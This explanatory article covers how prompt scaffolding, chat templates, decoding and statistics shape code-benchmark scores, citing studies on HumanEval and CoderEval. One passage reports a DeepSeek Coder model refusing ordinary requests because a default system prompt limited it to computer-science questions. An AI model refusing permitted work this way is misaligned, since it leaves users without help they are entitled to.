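# How system prompts, requested explanations and task instructions change the measured performance of code-generating language models

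## What does a code benchmark score measure, and where does the prompt enter it?

A code benchmark is a collection of programming problems, each with tests that check whether a program solves it. Researchers use them to compare large language models, which generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The usual score is the share of problems for which the model's program passes every test.

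A model receives each benchmark problem in a prompt, which may also contain a description of the model's role, an instruction, some solved examples or a request to explain the answer. All the text around the problem is called *prompt scaffolding*. Two laboratories can choose different scaffolding for the same model and problems, and publish different scores. To judge whether the scaffolding caused the difference, readers need to know how a score is produced and how much it varies by chance.

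### One problem, from dataset to score

Many studies of prompts use HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced it to test Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public code from GitHub. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published exercises. OpenAI's description of the dataset lists five fields for each problem: an identifier, the prompt, a reference solution, the tests and the name of the function to test. Only the prompt field goes to the model. An invented problem in the same format looks like this:

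```python
def longest_run(values: list) -> int:
    """Return the length of the longest run of equal neighbours.
    >>> longest_run([4, 4, 7, 7, 7, 1])
    3
    >>> longest_run([])
    0
    """
```

The first line is the function's signature, with its name, argument and types. The text between the triple quotes is the docstring, where Python programmers describe what a function does. The lines after the arrows are example calls with their results. The tests are hidden from the model and might use a list with one element, a list of words and an empty list as inputs.

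In 2021, Chen and colleagues gave Codex a function's signature and docstring, and Codex continued the text as it would any Python file. Generation ended when the model produced a stop sequence, such as a new line starting with "def", "class" or "print", because otherwise it would have gone on to write more functions. A harness (the software that builds prompts, calls the model and reads its replies) then joined the continuation to the prompt and ran the result against the tests. OpenAI's *human-eval*, the official harness, marks each program as passed, failed or timed out.

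Chat models need two more steps. Before the model receives any input, a chat template turns the messages into a single string, with special markers that show where each message begins and whether it comes from the system, the user or the model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running models, stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are built on the same base model but use different markers, and the guide warns of drastically worse performance with the wrong ones. The last marker usually opens the model's turn. If the harness leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

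The other extra step is code extraction, which picks the program out of a reply that often mixes prose with code. EvalScope, another evaluation toolkit, takes the code from a markdown code block if the reply has one. A correct program counts as a failure if the extraction rule misses it. EvalScope also allows four seconds per problem by default. The computer matters a little too, and OpenAI warns that some correct programs can fail on a machine short of memory.

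A score of 85% describes a model together with a prompt, a template, an extraction rule and a set of tests. Changing the prompt can change the program the model writes. It can also change only the format of the reply, which affects the chance that the harness extracts the program.

### The same problem in four wrappers

Here is how a harness might present `longest_run` in four ways. The problem text is identical each time.

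| Wrapper | Text added to the problem | Typical reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare function header | None | The body of the function, or a chat reply about it |
| Task instruction | "Read the following function signature and docstring, and fully implement the function described." | The whole function |
| System prompt | The task instruction, plus a separate system message: "You are a highly skilled code generator." | The whole function |
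| Requested explanation | "Explain your approach in a few sentences, then write the function." | Prose, then the function |

The task instruction in the table is the first half of the default in Inspect Evals' *HumanEval*, a version of the benchmark in a British government collection of evaluations. The second half restricts the reply to the function's code. A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face asks instead for "a self-contained Python script" inside a markdown code block. Both harnesses report a HumanEval score, but their instructions can lead a model to return different code. Many HumanEval problems open with an import line that the signature depends on. A model that returns only the function may omit this line, and the program then crashes unless the harness restores it. A model asked for a script may add sample inputs and print statements.

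A system prompt is a message, separate from the user's, that sets the model's role and general rules. The simplest system prompt in Cheng and Mastropaolo's (2026) *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* opens with the sentence in the table, and four longer versions each add one rule to the version before. The rules tell the model to respect the signature, to handle invalid inputs with exceptions where appropriate, to reason privately before writing, and to cover enough edge cases to pass all potential tests. A model may receive a system message even when the system field is empty, because some templates insert a default. Qwen2.5's template did, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* notes, but Qwen3's does not.

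The requested explanation in the last row is prose that the prompt asks for before or after the code. It uses tokens, and harnesses limit how many a reply can contain. Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fault in our Stars*, measured HumanEval's reference solutions at 54 tokens on average and 240 at most, and allowed their models 512. That limit is ample for code alone, but a few paragraphs of explanation before the function could use up much of it.

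Harness settings can also change the prompt. *Chat Templates*, the manual for the common open-source harness lm-evaluation-harness, describes separate options for applying the chat template, adding a system instruction and supplying the first words of the model's reply. Readers can't fully determine the prompt behind a published score if they know the harness but not these settings.

### Scaffolding and task description

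All four wrappers contain the same *task description*, the statement of the problem with its constraints and examples, so `longest_run` has to do the same thing in each. If removing the system prompt or the instruction changes the score, the cause is either how the model responds to the changed wrapper or how the harness processes the reply.

Removing part of the task description, by contrast, can leave the required behavior unclear. Suppose a researcher deletes the second example, which shows the empty list. The remaining text does not specify what the function should return when there are no values. Returning zero and raising an error are both reasonable, but the hidden tests still accept only zero. A model that now fails the problem may be as good at programming as before but have a worse specification to work from. Deleting the first example does less harm, because the sentence above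 it already gives the rule.

In *Piloting Copilot and Codex*, Döderlein, Khelladi and colleagues (2022) give a small case of both kinds of change. They gave GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on a Codex model, a HumanEval problem that asks for the biggest even number in a range, or -1 if there is none. Copilot got it wrong. When they added the sentence "Write a quick algorithm to solve this problem.", Copilot got it right, although the sentence contains no information about the task. When they then removed the examples, the answer was wrong again. Those examples only illustrate a rule that the docstring states in full, so even a redundant part of the description seemed to matter. This is one problem with one program per prompt, from a product whose sampling settings the researchers did not know, so it shows that an answer can change with the wording but not how often.

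Some prompts fall on the border between scaffolding and task description. Cheng and Mastropaolo's rule about invalid inputs is part of the system prompt, but a model could treat an empty list as invalid and raise an exception, contradicting the second example of `longest_run`. The score could then fall because the model followed the system prompt's rule instead of the task description.

Benchmark task descriptions contain flaws even before researchers edit them. Siddiq and colleagues examined 3,566 prompts from nine benchmarks and found misspellings, unclear sentences and irregular docstrings. Their fixes to the HumanEval prompts could raise scores in Python but made no significant difference in Java. The "original prompt" that a study uses as its baseline may therefore be unclear or contain errors.

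### The model and the way it generates

The natural wrapper depends on the kind of model. A *base model* has only learned to continue text. An *instruction-tuned model* has been trained further on conversations so that it responds to requests. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation of Alibaba's open models, distinguishes Base models, which have not learned the chat template, from Instruct models, which follow it. A third type, Thinking, writes out intermediate reasoning before the answer; such models are called *reasoning models*. The bare header works well for a base model because a docstring usually comes before the function body in a Python file. For an instruction-tuned model, a header without a request leaves it unclear whether the user wants the function completed or discussed.

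Prompts can also include *few-shot examples*, which are solved problems placed before the real one. Zero-shot prompts have none, and Cheng and Mastropaolo's few-shot prompts have three. The harness also affects how these examples are formatted, which readers rarely see. When its chat template is switched on, lm-evaluation-harness by default presents each example as a user message followed by a model reply, so the examples look like earlier parts of the conversation. Another setting turns this formatting off.

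Decoding is the rule for choosing each token. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable one. *Sampled decoding* draws one at random according to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called the temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. As T approaches 0, nearly all the probability moves to the top token and sampling turns into greedy decoding, so researchers write greedy decoding as T = 0.

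Sampling adds chance to the score. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that the largest Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. If the first problem were run twice with the same prompt, one run would pass and the other fail 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). For the second problem, this would happen 28% of the time. Someone who compares two prompts using one sampled program per problem will therefore see differences even if the prompts are equally good. Greedy decoding avoids this noise, but it produces only one program per prompt, and a slight change in wording can change which program that is when two were almost equally likely.

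### pass@k

The standard measure, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating n programs for each problem, with n at least as large as k, and counting the number c that pass. For one problem the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain only failures, so one minus the fraction is the share with at least one success. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

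If 3 of 10 programs are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30, which is the share of correct programs. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs from the ten and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.30)⁵, which gives 0.83, is biased and on average too low.

The choice of k changes what a pass@k score means. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per problem (pass@1) and 70.2% with a hundred (pass@100), but the second figure depends on being able to identify a correct program among the hundred, which the benchmark does by running tests. Pass@1 is closer to the experience of a user who takes the first answer. The best temperature also changes with k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100,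 because more varied programs help only when several attempts count. A prompt that makes a model's programs more varied could likewise raise pass@5 and lower pass@1.

The number of programs generated per problem also varies. Chen and colleagues generated 200, while Inspect Evals generates five by default. Many prompt studies generate only one, using greedy decoding, in which case pass@1 is the fraction of problems solved.

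### The benchmarks

HumanEval has few tests per problem. Chen and colleagues report an average of 7.7, while Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) count 9.6 in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*. The latter built HumanEval+, which keeps the 164 problems and has about 764 tests for each. They asked ChatGPT for difficult inputs, varied those inputs automatically, and checked each program's output against that of a correct solution. Across 26 models, pass@k fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on k. One program that HumanEval had accepted was supposed to return a sorted list but scrambled the order in its last step. A `longest_run` program that starts its counter at 1 would also go undetected, since it gets the first example right and fails only on the empty list. A prompt that makes a model more careful with unusual inputs therefore gains it no points on a benchmark that never tests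 them.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that more than 70% of functions in popular open-source projects rely on something beyond the language and its standard library. They then built *CoderEval* from functions in real projects, with 230 problems in Python and 230 in Java, at six levels of dependence on other code. Each problem has its original docstring and a second one written by an experienced engineer, so researchers can change the task description while keeping the tests the same.

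*LiveCodeBench* (2024) keeps adding new contest problems to limit the advantage of models trained on old ones. According to its subtitle, *BigCodeBench* focuses on "diverse function calls and complex instructions".

SWE-bench uses larger tasks, in which the model is given a code repository and a report of a fault and has to edit the code to fix it. The original *SWE-bench* (2023) has 2,294 issues from GitHub, and the best model at the time, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators later released SWE-bench Verified because some of the original tasks had vague descriptions or tests that were too specific, according to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024).

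Several of these no longer separate the strongest models. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, measured GPT-4.1, which is well behind the current frontier, at 89.6% on HumanEval+ with a plain prompt. The model fails only 17 problems, so no prompt can add more than about 10 points, while a bad one can take away far more. HumanEval has also been public since 2021, and Siddiq and colleagues found signs that GPT-3.5-Turbo and CodeGen-2.5 had already seen it in training. HumanEval and HumanEval+ are no longer useful tests of frontier models, and neither is SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI (September 2026), in "SWE-bench Verified", reports that OpenAI judged in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems and many of the audited tests rejected correct solutions. CoderEval and BigCodeBench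 are public too, and old results on them are weak evidence about today's best systems. LiveCodeBench is designed to be less affected by this exposure, provided the evaluator uses problems newer than the model.

A saturated benchmark can still show that a prompt changes a weaker model's behaviour, and most of the evidence on prompts comes from weaker models tested on such benchmarks.

### How large a difference has to be

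On a benchmark of 164 problems, each problem is worth about 0.6 percentage points. The *standard error* indicates how much a score would typically vary between sets of similar problems. If p is the share of n problems solved, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 85% on 164 problems, that is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 164), or about 2.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, in this case from about 79.5% to 90.5%. At a score of 50%, the standard error rises to 3.9 points.

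This is the right yardstick for a single score and a poor one for comparing two prompts. Both prompts face the same 164 problems, so an unusually hard selection pulls both scores down together and mostly cancels out of the difference. The useful information lies in the *discordant problems*, those that the model solves under one prompt and fails under the other. Suppose the results look like this:

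| | Solved with prompt B | Failed with prompt B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved with prompt A | 127 | 12 |
| Failed with prompt A | 5 | 20 |

A model solves 139 of 164 problems (84.8%) with prompt A and 132 (80.5%) with prompt B, a fall of 4.3 percentage points. With prompt B it fails 12 problems that it solved with prompt A and solves 5 that it had failed. The other 147 problems have the same result under both prompts.

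*McNemar's test* checks whether a split of 12 to 5 is more lopsided than chance would produce. If the prompts were equally good, each discordant problem would be as likely to go one way as the other. With b problems lost and c gained, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), here 49/17, or 2.88. Equally good prompts would produce a statistic above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so researchers conventionally treat a result above that value as significant. The fall of 4.3 points on HumanEval is therefore not significant evidence that prompt B is worse, nor is it evidence that the prompts are equal, since the 95% interval for the fall runs from about −0.6 to 9.1 points.

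The size of the fall alone does not show whether it is statistically significant. If prompt B had lost seven problems and gained none, the score would still have fallen by 4.3 points, but the statistic would have been 7. Readers therefore need the numbers of problems lost and gained, as well as the two percentages, to check a study's result.

For small counts, an exact version of the test calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly instead of using the 3.84 approximation. The two versions can disagree when a result is close to the significance threshold. In one of Jadhav and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4o-mini fell from 79.3% to 73.2%, and their figures imply that it lost 18 problems and gained 8. The formula gives 3.85, which is barely significant. The exact test gives a p-value (the probability of a split at least this uneven if the prompts did not differ) of 0.076, the value they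 report, which is not significant at the 5% level.

Studies often also report an *odds ratio*, which for paired results is b/c. In the example it is 12/5, or 2.4, which means there are 2.4 losses for every gain. A ratio of 1 means losses and gains are equal. The estimate is imprecise because so few problems changed, with a 95% interval of about 0.85 to 6.8. The ratio also doesn't reflect the share of problems that changed. Twelve losses and five gains out of 1,640 problems would give the same 2.4, but the score would fall by only 0.4 points.

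All of this assumes one comparison. A 5% threshold accepts one false alarm in twenty tests where nothing is going on, so someone who runs twenty independent tests of useless changes has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Comparisons that the researcher picks after seeing the scores need it most, because the choice itself searches through many pairs. (Reporting a model's best score out of many prompts flatters the model for the same reason.)

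Jadhav and colleagues tried 27 prompts per model and report no correction for multiple comparisons. For GPT-4o-mini, they compared the best prompt with one added constraint (82.9%) to the worst with three (73.2%) and found a p-value of 0.004. There were six prompts of the first kind and eight of the second, which gives 48 possible pairs. A Bonferroni correction for 48 comparisons lowers the significance threshold to about 0.001, and the result does not meet it. For GPT-4o, they compared the highest-scoring of the 27 prompts (87.8%) to the lowest (75.0%), in effect choosing from 351 pairs, which lowers the threshold to 0.00014. The implied counts are 25 problems solved only with the better prompt and 4 solved only with the worse one. These give an exact p-value of about 0.0001, so this difference remains significant after correction. The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when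 comparisons share the same problems and prompts, as these do, so the GPT-4o-mini result may still be real. Confirming it would require a new set of problems and a single comparison chosen in advance.

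## Does a generic system prompt change the score?

A generic system prompt gives the model a role, or rules that would suit almost any programming problem. Evaluators often add such text without testing whether it helps. For example, the HumanEval prompt in *OpenCodeInterpreter* (2024) begins by describing the model as "an exceptionally intelligent coding assistant". In most direct tests, a generic system prompt raises or lowers the score by at most a few points, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The big exception is Java with solved examples in the prompt, where a longer system prompt raised one model's score by more than 20 points.

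### Five prompts of increasing length

Cheng and Mastropaolo published the most detailed of these tests in February 2026. They wrote the five system prompts by hand, and each adds a rule to the one before.

| Prompt | Length in tokens | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 21 | "You are a highly skilled code generator", plus one sentence stating the task |
| + signature | 48 | "Strictly adhere to the function signature" |
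| + exceptions | 69 | Handle invalid inputs and runtime issues, with exceptions "as appropriate" |
| + private reasoning | 100 | "carefully think step by step" before coding, and "keep this reasoning private" |
| + edge cases | 117 | Handle enough edge cases "to pass all potential unit tests" |

They ran these prompts on Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's open family of code models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and on GPT-OSS-20B, an open general-purpose model from OpenAI. The problems were CoderEval's 230 in Java and 230 in Python. They tested each system prompt with no examples, with the same three examples for every problem, and with three examples that a search program picked for their similarity to the problem. They scored the results in three ways: one program generated by greedy decoding, one program sampled at temperature 1, and pass@5 at temperature 1. Four models, five prompts,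 three example settings, two languages and three scores make 360 configurations.

The researchers compared each longer prompt with the baseline using McNemar's test, then applied the Holm correction, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one less than that number, and so on.

### Results without examples

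These are the zero-shot scores with greedy decoding, in percent. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the baseline.

| Prompt | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Java** | | | | |
| Baseline | 32.61 | 32.61 | 37.39 | 39.57 |
| + signature | 35.65 | 36.52 | 37.39 | 42.17 |
| + exceptions | 27.39* | 35.65 | 41.74 | 37.83 |
| + private reasoning | 26.96* | 36.09 | 42.61* | 40.43 |
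| + edge cases | 26.52* | 35.22 | 39.57 | 40.00 |
| **Python** | | | | |
| Baseline | 18.70 | 19.57 | 23.91 | 20.87 |
| + signature | 19.13 | 20.87 | 26.52 | 24.35 |
| + exceptions | 15.22 | 20.00 | 24.35 | 20.43 |
| + private reasoning | 15.65 | 20.43 | 23.91 | 22.61 |
| + edge cases | 14.78 | 22.61 | 24.35 | 16.96 |

Only four of the 32 comparisons are significant. Three are losses in Java for the smallest model, whose score drops from 32.61% to 26.52% under the longest prompt. The fourth is a gain for Qwen-32B, from 37.39% to 42.61%, under the prompt that asks for private reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B's drop of almost four points in Python under the longest prompt is not significant.

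Even the four results marked significant are less secure than they appear. Cheng and Mastropaolo's odds ratios divide problems gained by problems lost, so a value below 1 means the prompt lowered the score. For Qwen-1.5B under the longest prompt, the ratio is 0.30, which, combined with the two scores, implies 20 problems lost and 6 gained. For Qwen-32B, the ratio is 4.00, which implies 16 gained and 4 lost. The exact p-values are about 0.009 and 0.012. If the correction covers only the four comparisons for one model in one language, both stay just under 0.05. If it covers all 32 comparisons in the table, they rise to about 0.30 and 0.37, and none of the four results remains significant. The correction must therefore have covered small groups of comparisons.

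When sampled at temperature 1, Qwen-1.5B again scored lower in Java with the longest prompt, falling from 28.26% to 20.87%, and the difference was again significant. Qwen-32B rose from 36.52% to 40.00% with private reasoning, but this gain was not significant. Still, Qwen-32B scored above its baseline in Java with each of the three longest prompts under every scoring method, so a real gain of a few points is plausible. All the runs used the same 230 problems, though, so they can't show whether the gain would carry over to others.

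The signature rule did not improve scores consistently. With greedy decoding, it slightly raised seven of the eight scores in the table and left the eighth unchanged, but at temperature 1 it raised three and lowered five.

Cheng and Mastropaolo also examined one Java problem, which they chose because Qwen-32B passed it under only one of the five prompts. The method has to read an input stream into a buffer. Under the baseline and the signature rule, the model wrote identical programs that used the wrong type of buffer. Under the next two prompts, it wrote programs that differ only in one line, which resets a field called `position`. The reference solution has no such field. The program with that line failed, and the other passed.

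The passing program came from the private-reasoning prompt, but the rule in that prompt has nothing to do with field names. The program also isn't very good. It reads the stream once, which works only if all the data is there, whereas the reference solution keeps reading until the stream ends. The researchers infer from this that the tests cover only the easy case. A longer prompt can evidently lead the model to write a different program, and whether that program passes may have little to do with what the added rule says.

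### Results with three examples

Few-shot examples changed the picture in Java. Here are the greedy scores when every problem came with the same three examples.

| Prompt (Java) | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 29.57 | 13.04 | 6.96 | 14.35 |
| + signature | 35.22* | 24.78* | 16.96* | 20.43* |
| + exceptions | 32.17 | 25.65* | 29.57* | 25.22* |
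| + private reasoning | 32.61 | 27.83* | 22.61* | 26.09* |
| + edge cases | 33.04 | 28.70* | 27.83* | 29.57* |

Qwen-32B solved 16 of the 230 problems under the baseline and 68 with the signature and exception rules. The odds ratio of about 27 implies that it gained 54 problems and lost 2. This difference would remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

However, it was the fixed examples that had lowered the scores. Without them, Qwen-32B scored 37.39% under the same baseline prompt. For all three of the larger models, the best score with fixed examples is below the worst score without any. The longer system prompts recovered part of the loss, but someone using these models for Java would have done better to delete the examples.

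Examples picked by similarity hurt Qwen-32B less, and its greedy score rose from 17.83% under the baseline to 36.09% with the exception rule. GPT-OSS-20B scored 44.78% at temperature 1 with similar examples and the longest prompt, above its best zero-shot score of 42.61%. The difference is five problems, and the researchers did not test it for significance.

Python hardly moved. With fixed examples and greedy decoding, Qwen-32B stayed between 22.17% and 23.91% under all five prompts, and no model showed a significant change. Across every setting in the study, only two of 144 Python comparisons are significant. Both concern pass@5 for Qwen-1.5B: a loss without examples and a gain with fixed ones. (One of the paper's summaries states that Python had no significant gains at all, which overlooks the second.)

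Cheng and Mastropaolo suggest that the system prompt matters so much when examples are included because the examples contain misleading patterns, which explicit rules help the model to ignore. They also suggest that large code models already have strong tendencies in writing Java, which unrelated examples disrupt, and that Java's explicit types give a rule more to act on than Python does. These explanations are conjecture, because no experiment in the study varies the quality of the examples while holding everything else fixed, and the close reading of the stream problem comes from the zero-shot setting, which includes no examples.

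Wrong method signatures probably explain only part of the drop that the examples caused in Qwen-32B's score. If they explained all of it, the signature rule should have recovered most of the lost points. It recovered 10 points, and the exception rule, which has nothing to do with signatures, recovered almost 13 more. Adding the private-reasoning rule then lowered the score by 7 points.

The pass@5 results suggest a problem with reliability more than with ability. Given five attempts per problem, Qwen-32B solved 42.17% of the Java problems with fixed examples and the exception rule, practically the same as the 42.61% it solved with the baseline prompt and no examples.

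The examples may instead have changed the format of the replies. The researchers stripped language names and stray text from some replies because these stopped the code from compiling. If the examples produced another format that this cleaning missed, the result would look like bad programming. A count of compilation failures under each prompt would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give one.

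### Limits of the design

Every condition in the study includes a system prompt. The baseline prompt assigns the model a role and states the task, so the results measure the effect of adding rules to a short system prompt. They can't show whether the short prompt was better than having no system prompt.

They also don't isolate any single rule. The private-reasoning prompt that helped Qwen-32B also contains the signature rule and the exception rule, and it is almost five times as long as the baseline. The gain could come from one of the rules, a combination of them, or the extra text. The private-reasoning rule would be an odd explanation for the gain, because Qwen2.5-Coder has no hidden place to write its reasoning. It can either put the reasoning in the reply, which breaks the rule, or go straight to the code.

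Comparing each prompt with the next one comes a little closer to showing the effect of one rule. In Java without examples, Qwen-1.5B falls from 35.65% to 27.39% when the prompt adds the exception rule to the signature rule, a net loss of 19 problems. That is more than in any of the comparisons with the baseline. Needless exceptions could explain the drop, but Cheng and Mastropaolo don't report what the newly failing programs did wrong. They also report no p-value for this step, because they tested each prompt only against the baseline.

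A cleaner design would test all 16 on/off combinations of the four rules and add an empty prompt as a seventeenth. Jadhav and colleagues crossed persona, tone and output format in roughly this way. Testing several wordings of each rule would also help separate the effect of the rule from the effect of its phrasing.

### Two meanings of "no system prompt"

Adding an empty condition is harder than it sounds, because of the chat template. Qwen's *chat template.jinja*, the file that formats messages for Qwen2.5 models, contains a simple branch. If the first message is a system message, the template uses its content. Otherwise it inserts a default. The model can therefore receive three different inputs:

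| What the harness sends | What a Qwen2.5 model receives |
| --- | --- |
| No system message | "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." |
| A system message with no text | An empty system message |
| A system message with text | That text, without the default |

A researcher could describe either of the first two rows as "no system prompt". Ollama's *qwen2.5-coder*, a version of the code model packaged for personal computers, has the same default sentence. Cheng and Mastropaolo always supplied their own system prompt, which replaces the default. Someone who runs Qwen2.5-Coder without a system message is therefore using a sixth prompt, which the study did not test.

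Hugging Face says default system prompts like this are common because they help a model answer questions such as "Who are you?" Qwen3 has none, according to Qwen's documentation, so when a harness sends no system message to either generation, only the older one runs with a default prompt as an extra instruction.

Some default system prompts contain more than an introduction. One template for a DeepSeek Coder model included an instruction to answer only questions about computer science. *It seems that this model sometimes ignores user instruction*, a user report on Hugging Face, says the model refused other requests until the user deleted the default prompt. Llama's template adds a knowledge cutoff and a date. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) removed these lines so that all its models would have system prompts in the same format. If a template fills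 in today's date, the benchmark prompt changes slightly every day.

The term "system prompt" is ambiguous for GPT-OSS. The example prompt in OpenAI's format for the model opens with a system message that introduces the model as ChatGPT and gives two dates and a reasoning level. XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, a guide from a toolkit for training models, explains that the format also has a developer role. Software that runs GPT-OSS usually puts an application's own instructions there. Cheng and Mastropaolo's prompts may therefore have been added after GPT-OSS-20B's standard system message, whereas they replaced Qwen2.5-Coder's default system prompt.

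A benchmark that calls Claude through Anthropic's programming interface tests the model without the system prompt that most people's conversations include. Anthropic publishes the long system prompts of its Claude apps, and Willison noted in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that they apply only in the web and mobile apps. When he called Claude Opus 4 through the programming interface, its answer about itself was much less specific.

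### Comparisons with an empty prompt

OpenAI published one of the few direct comparisons of system prompts on a code benchmark in April 2024, in the first version of its *simple-evals* repository. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, preserves a copy of the results. Claude 3 Opus scored 84.8% on HumanEval with the empty system message that Anthropic's documentation suggested. It scored 82.9% with a message that gave the model's name, its maker and the current date.

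The difference is about three problems out of 164. OpenAI did not publish how many problems the model solved with only one of the two messages. The evidence of harm would be strongest if the model solved three problems only with the shorter message and none only with the longer one. Assuming one program per problem, McNemar's statistic would then be 3, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The comparison therefore can't establish that the longer message lowered the score. OpenAI itself described these runs as limited.

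The same table gives HumanEval scores for three versions of GPT-4 Turbo, each tested with two generic system messages that don't mention code. One introduces the model as ChatGPT and gives two dates, and the other is "You are a helpful assistant." Switching from the first to the second changed the scores by +0.6, +1.5 and −1.6 points, so the direction of the change depended on the version.

OpenAI's *simple evals* no longer includes the Claude comparison. It lists only Anthropic's own figure for the model, with the prompt marked as unknown. The GPT models in the newer table all have the "helpful assistant" message. The o-series reasoning models have no system prompt because, according to OpenAI, they do not support one. The table's GPT-4.1 and o3 scores therefore come from different prompt setups, although the difference is probably tiny. In its notes, OpenAI also describes role-playing prompts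 such as "You are an expert software programmer" as carryovers from base models and from models that were worse at following instructions. That is a reasonable explanation of the habit, but the table does not test it.

*Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (2024) compares an empty system prompt with one that tells the model to begin its answer with a Python code block. The tasks were questions that a model could answer by writing and running a program. The average score was 77.2 with the empty prompt and 75.5 with the instruction. When the researchers also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the gap shrank to 0.3 points. This system prompt specifies the answer's format, so the result is only indirect evidence about the effect of prompts that assign a general role or list good practices.

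Outside code, *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares default, empty and persona system prompts. The default tended to give the best results. One persona made Qwen3-8B significantly less reliable but had little or no effect on Llama-3.3-70B. Qwen3 has no default system message, so its drop is relative to having no system message. The researchers also note that the providers of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, recommend an empty system prompt. These results don't measure whether programs pass their tests, but they are a good reason to include the provider's recommended setting in any comparison.

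### Searching for a better system prompt

All of these prompts are short and written by hand, and a better one might exist. *SPRIG* (Zhang, Ergen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for one. The researchers began with 300 system prompts from earlier research, sorted them into nine categories, and had GPT-4o expand them into 9,000 short components, such as "Let's think step by step". A genetic algorithm then combined the components over 25 rounds. In each round it discarded the half of the prompts that a trained scoring model ranked lowest, made new prompts by editing and mixing the better ones, and tested a sample of 100 on benchmarks.

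The search improved average scores by about 10% over a blank system prompt on three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Most of the useful components were instructions on how to approach a question, such as breaking it into parts. The algorithm selected role statements, such as "you are an AI assistant", far less often than it would have by chance. This is fairly strong evidence that role statements don't generally raise accuracy, at least for models of that size.

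The evidence is much weaker for code, because the 42 benchmarks cover reasoning, mathematics, social understanding, common sense, faithfulness, knowledge and language understanding, with no category for programming. The gains were largest in mathematics and reasoning, which might suggest that code would benefit too, but they were small for knowledge questions, so these results don't show where code would fall. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three models, a "blank" system prompt could mean either an empty message or the default sentence.

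Zhang and colleagues also tried the system prompts optimised for smaller models on larger models from the same three families, with roughly 70 to 120 billion parameters, and found no significant improvement. Only combining optimised system and task prompts helped, by 1.6%.

Evidence from current frontier models is more limited and comes mostly from their developers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reported that the company had cut more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic gave no scores or margin of error, and the remaining text may still affect performance.

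A single generic sentence can still greatly change how these models write code. In November 2026, Willison quoted Anthropic's prompting guide for Claude Fable 5.2, which recommends telling the model that it is the "owner and long-term maintainer" of the codebase. In Anthropic's tests on small coding tasks, the model merged duplicated code into a shared function in fewer than 10% of runs without the sentence and in about 75% with it. Duplicated code can pass the same tests as a shared function, so this change could go undetected in a benchmark that reports only pass@1.

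## What happens when the task instruction is removed or changed?

The task instruction is the sentence that tells a model what to do with a problem, such as "complete this function". No published experiment on a recent model seems to have removed only that sentence. The closest studies changed the instruction along with something else, or added a second instruction. They suggest that models don't always follow an added instruction, and that following one can raise one score while lowering another.

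### What a model does with a bare function header

A base model needs no task instruction because it continues the file, but an instruction-tuned model has to infer what the user wants. Given only the header of `longest_run`, it could reasonably write the function, explain the docstring, or review the header and suggest a clearer name. Only the first reply can pass the tests. The example calls in the docstring make it most likely that the user wants the function, so a capable model may write it almost every time, but this is an expectation and not a measured result.

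Research teams have usually avoided the problem by writing their own instructions, which ask for different things. *WizardCoder* (2023) used "Create a Python script for this problem". *OpenCodeInterpreter* told the model to do "the completion only" and forbade changes to the given code. *RLEF* (2024) asked for a solution that passes the tests. *ProSA* (2024), a study of how sensitive models are to wording, tried twelve versions of the instruction on the same HumanEval problems, but some also add a role ("You are a very helpful AI assistant") or ask for a markdown code block. A difference in scores between two such versions could come from the role or the format rather than the instruction.

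### The instruction-tuning tax

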